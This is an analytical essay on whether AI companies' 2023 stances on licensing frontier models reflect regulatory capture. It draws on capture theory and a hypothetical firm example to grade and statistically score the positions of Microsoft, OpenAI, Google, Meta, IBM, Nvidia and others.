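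Free models could also hurt Meta's competitors, since a business that could run Llama 2 on its own machines had less reason to pay OpenAI. Meta would have lost this advantage if licensing had ended the open release of frontier models, though it could still have used its own closed models to improve its apps and sell ads. Meta could have afforded the lawyers and testers a license would require, so the pre-release conditions would have been easier for it to meet than for a start-up. Its problem was with the conditions that applied after release.

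Meta restricted who could use Llama 2 and how. Under the model's terms, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse for any reason. That applied to only a few companies, such as Google and Apple. Meta also prohibited people from using Llama 2's output to improve other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected that the model did not qualify. In July, Zuckerberg told investors that cloud companies reselling Llama 2 should share some of the revenue with Meta, though he did not expect Meta's share to be large at first.

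Hugging Face depended on open models far more directly than Meta did. It hosted them for free and sold businesses extra features and computing power for running them. Delangue told the House committee that users had shared more than 200,000 models, including 5,000 in the previous week. Quartz later put the number above 300,000, with more than 50,000 organizations using the platform. Delangue himself said that companies mostly used smaller, specialized models, so a license for frontier models would have applied to almost none of those on the platform. But many of the smaller models were adaptations of larger ones, particularly Llama 2. If Meta had stopped releasing its best models, Hugging Face's users would have had less to build on.

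Investors had valued Hugging Face at $2 billion in 2022, in a round led by the venture capital firm Lux Capital. Shahin Farshchi, a partner at Lux, testified alongside Delangue at the June hearing and warned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were entrenching their dominance by investing in AI start-ups that needed their computing power. Two months later Hugging Face raised another $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Salesforce led the round, joined by Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and IBM. Google and Amazon also invested in Anthropic, so they backed both a leading developer of closed models and the main library of open ones.

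## The capture argument, premise by premise

Yann LeCun accused the heads of three rival AI companies of trying to capture their regulator, and Arvind Krishna warned that licensing could lead to capture by accident. Economists and political scientists have argued about the term "capture" for decades, and people use it to mean at least three different things.

### A captured agency, a captured law and a lobbyist

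Carpenter and Moss (2014) say in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that capture occurs when an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Their definition covers both the law itself and how an agency applies it.

An agency is captured when the officials who apply the law have come to serve the industry, even if the law itself is sound. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that as the commission that supervised the railroads got older, it would increasingly take their view. Scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction, by someone who may have had a stake in the matter.

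A captured law favors the industry from the start, so even honest officials serve the industry when they apply it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The example comes from George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which most later writing on capture builds on.

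The third thing is a company's lobbying for a law like that. Lobbying is an attempt at capture, and it can fail.

In 2023, companies could only attempt capture, since Congress had passed no licensing law and no agency existed to apply one. But opposing a license could also have been an attempt at capture if the public needed that license, because Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases where companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires.

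Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to show three things. The first is an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong. The second is that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The third is that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Showing that a company had a motive or benefited is not enough. Nobody could have met this standard for AI licensing in 2023, because policy had not moved. People can still test the more modest claim that companies asked for licensing because they would gain from it.

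### The argument in four steps

Stigler thought that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". He argued that an industry would ask the government for rules when it could ask for money because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it, whereas a limit on newcomers protects the companies already there. In trucking, one of his examples, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to fewer than 16,000 in 1959, although the amount of freight had grown immensely and truckers kept applying for licenses.

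Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. A license burdens small and open-weight developers more than it burdens the leading closed ones.
2. The leading closed developers gain when a license holds those rivals back.
3. Companies support the rules they gain from.
4. Therefore, gain explains why companies supported licensing.

"As a rule" was an overstatement, as a critique on ProMarket says. The argument about AI doesn't need such a general claim, because it concerns only licensing and a few companies.

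### Who would bear the cost

Much of the cost of a license is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, testers and security staff whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred thousand. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can handle the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far better than small ones, and the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

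Microsoft's exemption for models below a threshold would have spared ordinary start-ups the cost of licensing, but not the companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Those companies could have avoided needing a license only by keeping their models small, which would in effect have kept them from competing at the frontier.

An exemption threshold could also win over hundreds of small developers who would otherwise fight the bill. Stigler observed that small firms often get more from the government than their market share would suggest. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 percent. Companies also lobby over where the threshold is set. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described attempts to weaken the European Union's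 AI Act by raising its compute thresholds and widening its exemption for open source.

One of those experts, an economist at an American think tank, doubted that compliance costs could keep anyone out when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A company that can raise a billion can presumably raise another thirty million for lawyers and testers. This argument is fairly convincing for a well-funded closed developer, though it leaves out what the developer would lose while waiting for approval. It doesn't apply to an open-weight developer, which can't monitor other people's copies however much it spends. So the first premise is stronger for open-weight developers above the threshold than for small developers in general.

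### When a costly rule pays

It may seem odd that a company would ask for a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how this can be profitable. Suppose a company sells x units at a price p, and each unit costs it a on average, so that its profit is (p − a)x. A new rule raises its average cost by Δa. The rule also raises its rivals' costs, so they sell less, and the company can now charge Δp more without losing sales. Its profit goes up if Δp is greater than Δa. Multiplying both sides by x gives the condition in dollars:

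Δp · x > Δa · x

The left side is the profit the company gains from weaker rivals, and the right side is its own cost of compliance. Calling them G and C, a company that cares only about profit will support the rule if

**G > C**

The rivals don't have to go out of business for this to work. Salop and Scheffman mention that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals and cost the leading firm almost nothing.

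Their theory fits a license imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* notes that the traditional work concerned variable costs, which rise with every unit sold. A company usually has no reason to raise its price because a fixed cost, such as that of a license, has gone up. A license therefore weakens rivals mainly when it makes them quit, stay small or never start, and G comes mostly from the customers those rivals would otherwise have served.

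In an invented case, Alder is a closed developer that takes in $2 billion a year. Cedar, a smaller closed developer whose model is just above the license threshold, takes in $100 million and makes a profit of $15 million. Birch gives its model weights away and makes $20 million a year helping businesses run them.

A license requires $30 million a year of testing, security and paperwork. Alder already does half of this, so it pays only $15 million extra, but it also loses $40 million in profit because each new model waits two months for approval, for a total cost of $55 million. Cedar pays the full $30 million and loses $5 million to delay. Birch can't meet the monitoring condition, so it has to stop releasing its best models and loses its $20 million business.

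Some of the businesses that used Birch's model now pay for a closed one. Each adds $40,000 a year to the profit of the company it chooses. If 2,000 of them choose Alder and 250 choose Cedar, Alder gains $80 million and Cedar $10 million. But Cedar's $15 million profit has become a $10 million loss, so it withdraws its large model. If all its customers, old and new, go to Alder, Alder gains another $25 million.

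| Firm | Gain from weaker rivals (G) | Cost of the license (C) | Stance if only profit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, large and closed | $105 million | $55 million | Support |
| Cedar, just above the threshold | $10 million | $35 million | Oppose |
| Birch, open-weight | Nothing | $20 million | Oppose |

This is the capture story as its proponents usually tell it, but small changes to the assumptions change the result. If a second closed developer of Alder's size takes half of the customers who move, Alder gains only $52.5 million, slightly less than the license costs it. If approval takes six months instead of two, the delay costs Alder $120 million, and it should oppose the license even without a second developer of its size. If Congress raises the threshold slightly, exempting Cedar's model, Cedar pays nothing, still gains customers from Birch, and should switch to supporting the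 license.

The number of leading companies is a problem for the second premise. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers market solutions to AI regulation, argues that fierce competition gives big AI companies a reason to seek protection from the government. It notes that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. This supports its point about motive, but it also means that several companies would share any business that other companies lost because of licensing, and none of them could be sure of leading when licensing took effect.

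### Do companies back the rules they gain from?

The economist Bruce Yandle started out assuming that businesses dislike costly regulation. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed rules, and he expected industry to welcome his help in getting rid of the bad ones. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalls that some industry representatives didn't oppose the costly rules, and a few feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of them.

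So companies do sometimes want regulation that costs them money. Whether they would want a new agency is less clear, because they can't know who will influence it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists other groups whose interests AI could threaten, including schools, the health care industry, lawyers and media companies. Any of these might persuade an AI agency to hold back the companies that had asked for it. In the example, a cautious executive at Alder might turn down an expected gain of $50 million a year if the agency might refuse the company's main product.

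A company may also ask for a rule without wanting it. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public support it much less in private. If an executive thinks Congress is unlikely to act, calling for a license has almost no downside and makes the company look responsible. G and C then do little to explain the company's public position, because the company expects neither the gain nor the cost.

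The third premise is still reasonable as a tendency. Executives have duties to investors, and a company that repeatedly lobbied for rules that hurt it would be unusual. But it is a weak basis for inferring the motive behind a single letter or hearing.

### From gain to explanation

Yandle's title refers to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support them because they can sell more illegal liquor when the bars are shut. A politician can talk about the Baptists' reasons while giving both groups what they want.

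The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers, and accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. In Yandle's story the Baptists and bootleggers are different people, but an AI executive could be both, believing that advanced models are dangerous and also noticing that a license would be good for business. Yandle later described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

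The argument fails at this step because the first three premises, even if true, show only that gain *could* explain a company's support. A company that sincerely feared its own models would also have asked for licensing. Stigler encouraged the inference from gain to motive, because he wanted economists to deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote a warning from another economist, Roger Noll, that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. A city that requires smoke alarms enriches the companies that make them, but that is poor evidence of why the council passed the rule.

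A selfish motive also would not make licensing a bad idea. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, in which it would be better to abolish the rule or start again. They say explicitly that a regulation could be meant entirely to serve an industry and still be only weakly captured.

Suppose Alder's lobbyists write the whole licensing law, purely to get rid of Cedar and Birch, and it costs customers $300 million a year in higher prices and lost choice. If the law also prevents accidents that would have cost the public an average of $500 million a year, the public gains $200 million a year. If it prevents only $100 million a year in accident costs, the public loses $200 million a year. Alder's motive is equally bad in both cases. To decide whether Congress should have passed the law, we would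 need to know how dangerous the models were and how well the license worked, which we can't learn from Alder's profits.

Motives still matter because a senator who can't judge a technical claim has to decide how far to trust the person making it. The senator should probably look harder at a proposal's details, such as the threshold, if its author stands to gain from them.

### The same test for opponents

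Conversely, a company that cares only about profit will oppose a license whenever C is greater than G. In the example, blocking the license is worth $20 million a year to Birch, so Birch has a financial reason to say that licensing is a plot by Alder. Birch might well be right about Alder, but it is no more disinterested in making the accusation than Alder is in proposing the license.

For this reason, Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, citing statements by LeCun and Clément Delangue among their examples. A post on the forum LessWrong uses the term ["reverse regulatory capture"] for an industry's tactic of complaining of capture to avoid regulation.

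If having something to gain is a reason to discount what Sam Altman said about licensing, it is an equally good reason to discount what LeCun said, and people who apply this test to only one side have usually already decided which side is right.

### Research on capture in AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They invited no one who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not believe that American policy on these systems was captured at that point, but many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

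Most of them worried that capture would produce weak rules, or none. Only three of the interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three experts were skeptical. One was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other thought AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep competitors out, because they hadn't yet made their products commercially successful.

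When the researchers asked how companies exerted influence, the most common answer was agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers think about, for example by arguing that regulation would let China win an AI race. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academia in 10. The study is good evidence of what informed people were worried about, but it can't show how often they were right, since the sample is small and much of the lobbying happens in private.

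*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. These are arguments for less regulation, so they fit corrosive capture much better than they fit a company asking for a license.

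The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list also includes contentious interpretations of copyright and privacy law, which would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition without evidence that they changed policy.

Other writers also see overregulation as a serious danger. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf and gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These are reasons to expect capture once an agency exists, but we still need the inequality to work out which companies would ask for one.

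### What the theory predicts for five kinds of company

Suppose Congress is considering a license like the one Microsoft proposed, which would apply only to the most capable models and require monitoring and customer checks after release. Suppose also that every company cares only whether G is greater than C.

Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. A free open-weight model is like margarine to a company that sells access to a closed model, but more like bread to a company that rents out computers, because people need somewhere to run it.

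| Type of company | Reasons to support the license | Reasons to oppose it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer with a cloud business | It can afford compliance, open rivals lose their best models, and work may move to its data centers | Delay, and lost income from hosting open models | Support, fairly definite if it is among the leaders |
| Closed challenger | Open rivals lose their best models | Compliance and delay take a larger share of its income, and the leader may keep its lead | Nothing definite |
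| Seller of services to businesses, with small models of its own | Its own models are exempt while its larger rivals pay | It has fewer good models to resell, and they may cost more | Nothing definite |
| Open-weight developer | Almost none, if the license covers its models | It can't meet the conditions after release | Oppose, definite |
| Model-hosting platform | Almost none | It loses the best models that its users adapt and run | Oppose, though perhaps not strongly |

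A small closed challenger is in Cedar's position, and a rich one is closer to Alder's. The challenger's income matters less than how its costs compare with the leader's. It should prefer rules that require things it already does and the leader doesn't, whether or not those rules are called a license.

The seller of services should welcome licensing if it mostly competes with the leading developers, since they would have to pay for licenses. If it mostly resells other people's models, it is a customer of the companies that need the license. Stigler found that people in licensed professions were less often employed by businesses than people in unlicensed ones, and he thought this was because businesses have an incentive to resist a license that makes their workers more expensive. A company that buys or resells models has a similar incentive.

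The prediction for the open-weight developer depends on the licensing threshold. If all its planned models are too small to need a license, it has no cost to avoid and might even gain if licensing delays its larger rivals. The platform might oppose the license less strongly, because its loss is mostly indirect.

The theory therefore makes a usable prediction for only three of the five types. A closed challenger or a seller of services could take either side, and its business could explain either choice afterwards.

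## Scoring the prediction: did market position match stance?

The simplest version of the capture story predicts that companies with closed frontier models and cloud businesses would want licenses, and that companies that released open weights would oppose them. Microsoft and Meta both fit, but they are a poor test because they are the two companies people usually have in mind when they tell the story. Google is a better test because its business looked a lot like Microsoft's.

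Each company's stance needs a grade. If the only choices were yes and no, Anthropic would land beside Meta, although Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop a release. Four grades keep the two apart:

- **Asks for licenses:** the company wants developers of the most capable models to need one.
- **Asks for mandatory tests:** a model must pass before release, but the developer needs no license.
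- **Prefers other rules:** the company proposes something else and doesn't attack licensing directly.
- **Rejects licenses:** the company, or somebody speaking for it, argues against them.

### Google's hub and spokes

Google published a white paper on AI policy on May 19, 2023, three days after Sam Altman's testimony and six days before Microsoft's Blueprint. *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023) announced the white paper. Google also sent a comment to NTIA by the June 12 deadline, when both licensing proposals were public and it could easily have endorsed them.

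Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model instead. Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* quotes its comment as supporting a central agency like NIST to inform sector regulators, "rather than a 'Department of A.I.'" For example, a banking regulator would review the credit decisions of Alder's customer, and the Food and Drug Administration would review a program that reads medical scans. NIST would advise both on technical matters, such as measuring a model's errors. According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), Google's reason was that regulators need to know their sectors.

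That is a good reason to let banking regulators handle banks, but a frontier model that nobody has released yet doesn't belong to a sector. NIST couldn't block its release without new powers from Congress. So under Google's plan, the company would mostly have decided for itself when a model was ready to release.

OpenAI answered the same request very differently. Its letter suggested that registration and licensing might be necessary for future foundation models that pose significant risks, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. Microsoft's letter again asked for licenses. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) described Google and OpenAI as having opposing ideas, which is fair on the question of a new agency.

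It is less clear that Google opposed licenses as such. Its argument was about who should regulate, and an existing agency can issue licenses, as the FAA does. "Prefers other rules" is therefore a safer grade for Google than "rejects licenses". (By July 2026, as Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws*, Google was proposing an industry-based regulator for frontier models, overseen by a federal agency.)

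### Nvidia's license for services

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, testified beside Brad Smith on September 12. In his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), he noted that people already need licenses for risky work such as flying, medicine and banking, and wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements" too. He was milder in person, saying that such services "could be" subject to licensing and certification "when necessary", according to Miller's transcript.

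Nvidia and Microsoft both discussed licensing in their testimony, but Nvidia's Dally wanted to license the service, whereas Microsoft mainly wanted to license the model. Under Dally's proposal, the bank might need a license for its credit program, but Alder and Birch would not need one for the models behind it. His proposal is stricter than IBM's, which required only an impact assessment from the bank, and it resembles the part of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework that covered high-risk situations.

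Senator Ossoff asked Dally which models should need a license. Dally said it depended on the application. A model that chooses a medical procedure can badly hurt a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature might waste some power. He thought the government could effectively regulate use and deployment but would find it hard to regulate the creation of models, since people could train them in any country and carry the parameters on a USB drive.

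Dally did treat frontier models as a special case. He wrote that they might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, and that developers must not release them before they are safe. But for the government's role, he pointed only to the White House's voluntary commitments, which Nvidia endorsed that day, and called them "a solid start". He also said that start-ups working on foundation models should face the same regulation as any other business.

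All of this suited Nvidia, which sold chips to nearly everybody who trained models. More developers mean more customers for Nvidia, and a rule on hospitals or banks doesn't reduce the number of developers much. Dally also insisted that no company or nation controlled a "chokepoint" in AI, while Dario Amodei had based his supply-chain controls on roughly the opposite belief. When Senator Blumenthal compared chips to nuclear technology, Dally answered that foreign customers would buy from somebody else, and that programmers would write their software for the other company's chips. In his written answers after the hearing, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Dally asked for policies that keep markets worldwide open to American firms. He may well have been right about losing programmers, but Nvidia also had a lot of sales to lose.

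Amazon had the largest cloud business, so its stance would have been very useful for testing the prediction, but it seems to have made no clear public statement about licensing in 2023. Sridhar and McComiskey's *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability* lists it among the signers of the July commitments. Its request two years later for "appropriate risk-based governance practices", reported in *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), is too vague and too late to grade.

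### The companies side by side

The table covers 2023 and includes the five companies whose proposals are described at length above, plus OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon.

| Company | Closed frontier model | Cloud business | Open-weight releases | Main customers | Stance on licenses | How directly its documents support the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, through OpenAI | Large | Small research models | Businesses and consumers | Asks for licenses | Directly |
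| OpenAI | Yes | None | No recent large language model | Consumers and businesses | Asks for licenses | Directly, though its June letter was tentative |
| Anthropic | Yes | None | None | Mostly businesses | Asks for mandatory tests | Directly on tests; it was silent on licenses |
| Google | Yes | Large | Older and smaller models | Advertisers | Prefers other rules | Directly on a new agency; by inference on licenses |
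| IBM | No | Smaller | A few specialized models | Businesses and governments | Rejects licenses | Directly, by October |
| Meta | No | None | Llama 2 | Advertisers | Rejects licenses | By inference in 2023; more clearly in March 2024 |
| Hugging Face | No | Sells some computing | Helped make BLOOM; hosts other people's models | Developers and businesses | Prefers other rules | Directly on audits and documentation; by inference on licenses |
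| Nvidia | No | Small | A few | Cloud companies and AI developers | Prefers other rules | Directly |
| Amazon | No | Largest | Few | Shoppers and businesses | Unknown | No clear statement |

Several of these entries are judgment calls. Microsoft counts as a closed developer because it paid for much of the work on GPT-4 and sold the result, although it did not build the model. IBM's entry would have been "prefers other rules" in May, and would have changed to "rejects licenses" only when Arvind Krishna attacked licenses in the fall.

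Meta's grade is the least certain because it rests on remarks Yann LeCun made in his own name and on a comment the company sent NTIA in 2024. Meta would get "prefers other rules" if the grade were based only on the company's 2023 documents.

Even Google's classification as a closed-model company is debatable. In a report on NTIA's work, Axios (2024) grouped Google with Meta as companies promoting more open systems, in contrast to Microsoft and OpenAI. That was reasonable in March 2024, a month after Google released its Gemma models with open weights. In June 2023, however, Google's best model was PaLM 2, which ran its chatbot Bard and was closed.

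### Three rules

There are three obvious ways to turn market position into a prediction:

1. Closed frontier developers want licenses, and other companies don't.
2. Owners of cloud businesses want licenses, and other companies don't.
3. Open-weight developers reject licenses, and other companies don't.

The first scoring uses a literal reading of the grades. A company counts as wanting licenses only if it asks for them, and as opposing them only if it rejects them. Microsoft, Google and IBM count as cloud owners, and Meta and Hugging Face as open-weight developers. Amazon is excluded because it has no grade, which leaves eight companies.

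| Rule | Right about | Wrong about | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers want licenses | Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Meta, Hugging Face, Nvidia | Anthropic, Google | 6 of 8 |
| Cloud owners want licenses | Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Hugging Face, Nvidia | OpenAI, Google, IBM | 5 of 8 |
| Open-weight developers reject licenses | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia | IBM, Hugging Face | 6 of 8 |

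Six out of eight is a weak score. Only two companies asked for licenses, so someone who knew nothing about the industry could also get six right by guessing that none did. The rule about closed developers does no better than this guess, and the rule about cloud owners does worse. Similarly, only IBM and Meta rejected licenses, so guessing that no company rejected them gets six right, the same score as the third rule.

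Most of the correct predictions are for companies without the trait that the rule uses. Among companies with the trait, the first rule is right about two of four, the second about one of three, and the third about one of two.

A more generous count would treat Anthropic's mandatory tests as a kind of license, because the government could use them to stop a release. The rule about closed developers then gets seven out of eight, the best result for any of the three rules, and misses only Google. The know-nothing guess drops to five. Every company that wanted the government to be able to block a frontier model had a closed frontier model. The cloud rule drops to four because Anthropic had no cloud business.

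The third rule can also be scored generously, by counting a company as an opponent of licenses if it either rejects them or prefers something else. The rule is then right about both Meta and Hugging Face, but its score falls to five because Google, IBM and Nvidia also become opponents, and none of them was mainly an open-weight developer. Being an open-weight developer may well have been enough to make a company oppose licensing, but other things clearly could too.

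### Google against Microsoft, Anthropic against OpenAI

Owning data centers doesn't seem to explain why some closed developers wanted licenses. Of the four, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for them, though Microsoft had a large cloud business and OpenAI had none. Google also had a large cloud business and Anthropic had none, and neither asked for licenses.

Google is the most damaging miss, because a leading closed developer with a cloud business was the one type of company that the theory fairly definitely predicted would support a license. Market position could still explain Google's stance in other ways. Google was behind OpenAI in 2023, so perhaps it feared that a license would keep it there. It also used AI in search, advertising, maps and much else, and might have worried about how a powerful new agency would affect those products. Or it may have expected sector regulators advised by NIST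 to be gentler than an agency that could refuse a model.

Each of these explanations is plausible and consistent with self-interest, but nobody needed them until Google's stance contradicted the prediction. If Google had asked for licenses, people would have cited its closed models and data centers as the reason, without asking why a company in second place wanted to preserve the existing ranking.

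The same problem is worse in IBM's case. IBM asked for rules on uses of AI, which fall mainly on its own customers. Since it sold AI to businesses and did not build frontier models, one might expect it to want duties placed on the companies that did. OpenAI and Google would have had to comply with those duties, and IBM's customers would have gotten safer models.

Some details make IBM's stance a little less puzzling. IBM did want some duties for model makers, and it had compliance software and other companies' open models to sell. Its bank customers already had to obey lending laws, so a rule that mostly repeated those laws might have cost them little.

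IBM's business can explain its position, but it could have explained the opposite position at least as well. The more careful version of the theory made no definite prediction for a company like IBM, so this case neither supports nor undermines it. IBM counts against the simple rule about cloud owners, although a defender of that rule could object that IBM's cloud was too small to matter.

### How much eight companies can prove

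The best score was seven out of eight, for the rule about closed developers when support for mandatory tests is counted. Three companies wanted licenses or tests, and all three were closed developers. Of the 56 ways to choose three companies out of eight, four consist entirely of closed developers, so stances assigned at random would match this pattern about 7 percent of the time. Under the literal grades, which count only Microsoft and OpenAI, the figure is 6/28, or about 21 percent.

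Even these figures overstate the support for the rule, because they treat the companies as independent. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer, sold the same model, and explicitly endorsed Altman's proposal in its Blueprint. If the two count as one company, seven remain, of which three are closed developers and two wanted licenses or tests. The chance that both of those two would be closed developers, if stance were unrelated to market position, rises to 3/21, or 14 percent. Google had also invested in Anthropic, and IBM and Meta had founded the AI Alliance together.

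The traits also occur together. Meta was the only big company whose best-known language model had open weights, and it also had no cloud business and earned nearly all its money from ads. If Meta disliked licensing, it is hard to tell whether this was because it released open weights or because it didn't need to sell AI. A company with both a large cloud business and open frontier models would help separate the two explanations, but there wasn't one in 2023.

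Anyone who proposes a rule now already knows what the companies said, so it is easy to find one that fits. For example, the rule that only the leader wants licenses scores eight out of eight, but it rests on a single case. GPT-4 was the leading model in the spring of 2023, and the two companies that sold it, Microsoft and OpenAI, were the two that asked for licenses. The rule is still sensible, since a leader has the most to gain from slowing its competitors.

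A good fit is weak evidence here because chance alone can produce one. Suppose someone flips a coin for each of the eight companies and treats heads as a trait. If they can decide afterwards whether heads means support or opposition, the trait has an 18/256 chance, or about 7 percent, of matching a given set of stances in at least seven cases. Someone who tries ten such traits has about an even chance of finding at least one that fits this well. Real companies have far more than ten traits to try, including age, size, investors, profits and home state.

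How companies are coded matters just as much. If Google counts as an open company, as in the Axios report, the rule about closed developers goes from seven out of eight to a perfect score. That would be the wrong choice for 2023, but a researcher could defend it with a citation.

A fairer test would fix the traits and the rule first and only then look at the stances of companies that nobody had considered.

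### Counting more letters

NTIA's consultation looks like a good place to find those companies because its request asked about licensing, among other possible requirements, and organizations sent about 175 of the comments (Goodman 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*). None of the report's eight recommendations is to license developers, although it suggests requiring independent evaluation or certification for some high-risk systems, in some cases before release.

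*Where are the good policy ideas?*, by the AI developer Imbue, counts submissions from 52 corporations, including Imbue itself, 31 industry groups, 76 nonprofits, 27 academic groups and 1,262 individuals. Twenty of the corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based", and by Imbue's account it was the only one of the twenty to oppose the approach. Twenty-seven corporations mentioned NIST, and every mention of its risk framework, or of a similar standard, was positive.

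Imbue did not count views on licensing, and its figures can't substitute for such a count. The corporations that mentioned NIST included Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and IBM, which together cover all four grades in the table. A company could praise NIST whatever it thought about licenses. Imbue published its data, so somebody could grade the 52 corporate letters. Many would be of little use, though, because they came from companies such as the payroll firm ADP and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, which would not have needed a license for a frontier model.

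Sridhar and McComiskey did look at licensing. They work for BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation programs for industry and had also submitted a comment. After reading a sample of the responses, they reported that many of the leaders in generative AI supported a federal licensing regime, and that this matched the predictions of groups worried about competition. They did not name the companies or give the sample size. Of the eight companies here, only Microsoft and OpenAI fit the description, so "many" seems too strong. Someone who read only their summary would think the evidence supported the capture story.

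A senator also shouldn't take a company's letter as evidence that the company is right about policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 potential AI regulations in the United States. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while governments, universities and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. A letter can still be excellent evidence of what a company wants, which is all the scoring needs.

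The largest coding exercise covers a later consultation, the White House's early 2025 request for advice on its AI Action Plan, which drew 10,068 responses. Carvão and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the responses by type of author and give each one up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or open AI innovator. They discarded 485 responses as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everybody else. They also read 45 responses closely, including all 16 from the large companies.

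As a check on the method, Gemini's labels were compared with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed about 99 percent of the time on the type of author and about 85 percent of the time on worldview. The labels were therefore fairly consistent, but two models can make the same mistake. The prompt also let Gemini use the filename to work out who had written a response, so a famous company's reputation may have influenced its label.

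Carvão and colleagues' groups don't match the 2023 split over licensing, although they concluded that companies' positions vary with their business model, size and perceived strategic advantage. They placed Microsoft with IBM among the companies that emphasize trust and voluntary standards, and OpenAI with Meta among the accelerationists. In 2023, the two companies in each of these pairs disagreed about licensing.

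## Interest or conviction: evidence that could tell them apart

Even if market position had predicted every company's stance on licensing, that wouldn't show that it caused the stance, because a single belief about AI's dangers could have produced both. Someone who fears that criminals will get hold of powerful AI has a reason both to keep a powerful model's weights private and to want the government to check such models. Someone who is more afraid of a few companies controlling AI has a reason to publish weights and to oppose a license that would stop people from publishing them.

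In a hypothetical group of 100 AI company founders, 50 mainly fear misuse, and 40 of these build closed models while ten release open weights. The other 50 mainly value openness, and 40 of these release open weights while ten build closed models. If all 100 tell Congress what they believe, 40 of the 50 closed companies will ask for licenses, but only ten of the 50 open ones will. Whether a company's models are open or closed would then predict its stance 80 percent of the time, even though none of the founders considered profit.

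The useful evidence comes from the 20 founders whose beliefs conflict with their business interests. If someone who fears misuse runs an open-weight company and still asks for a license that would ruin it, belief is probably the stronger cause. None of the five companies was a clear case of this in 2023. IBM came closest, since it defended open release while keeping its own Granite models closed, but it also made money from other companies' open models.

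Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either, because the business may have produced the belief. An executive who has sold closed models for years hears the arguments for them every day and may come to accept them. Better evidence comes from the order of events, what a company stood to lose from its own proposal, and whether its stance changed when its business did.

### Which came first

A belief that predates a business can't have come from it, although the company may have kept the belief because it was profitable. Timing is weaker evidence when the business came first. A company that asks for licenses only after it has a powerful model may want to protect its lead, or it may have noticed the danger only when it saw what the model could do.

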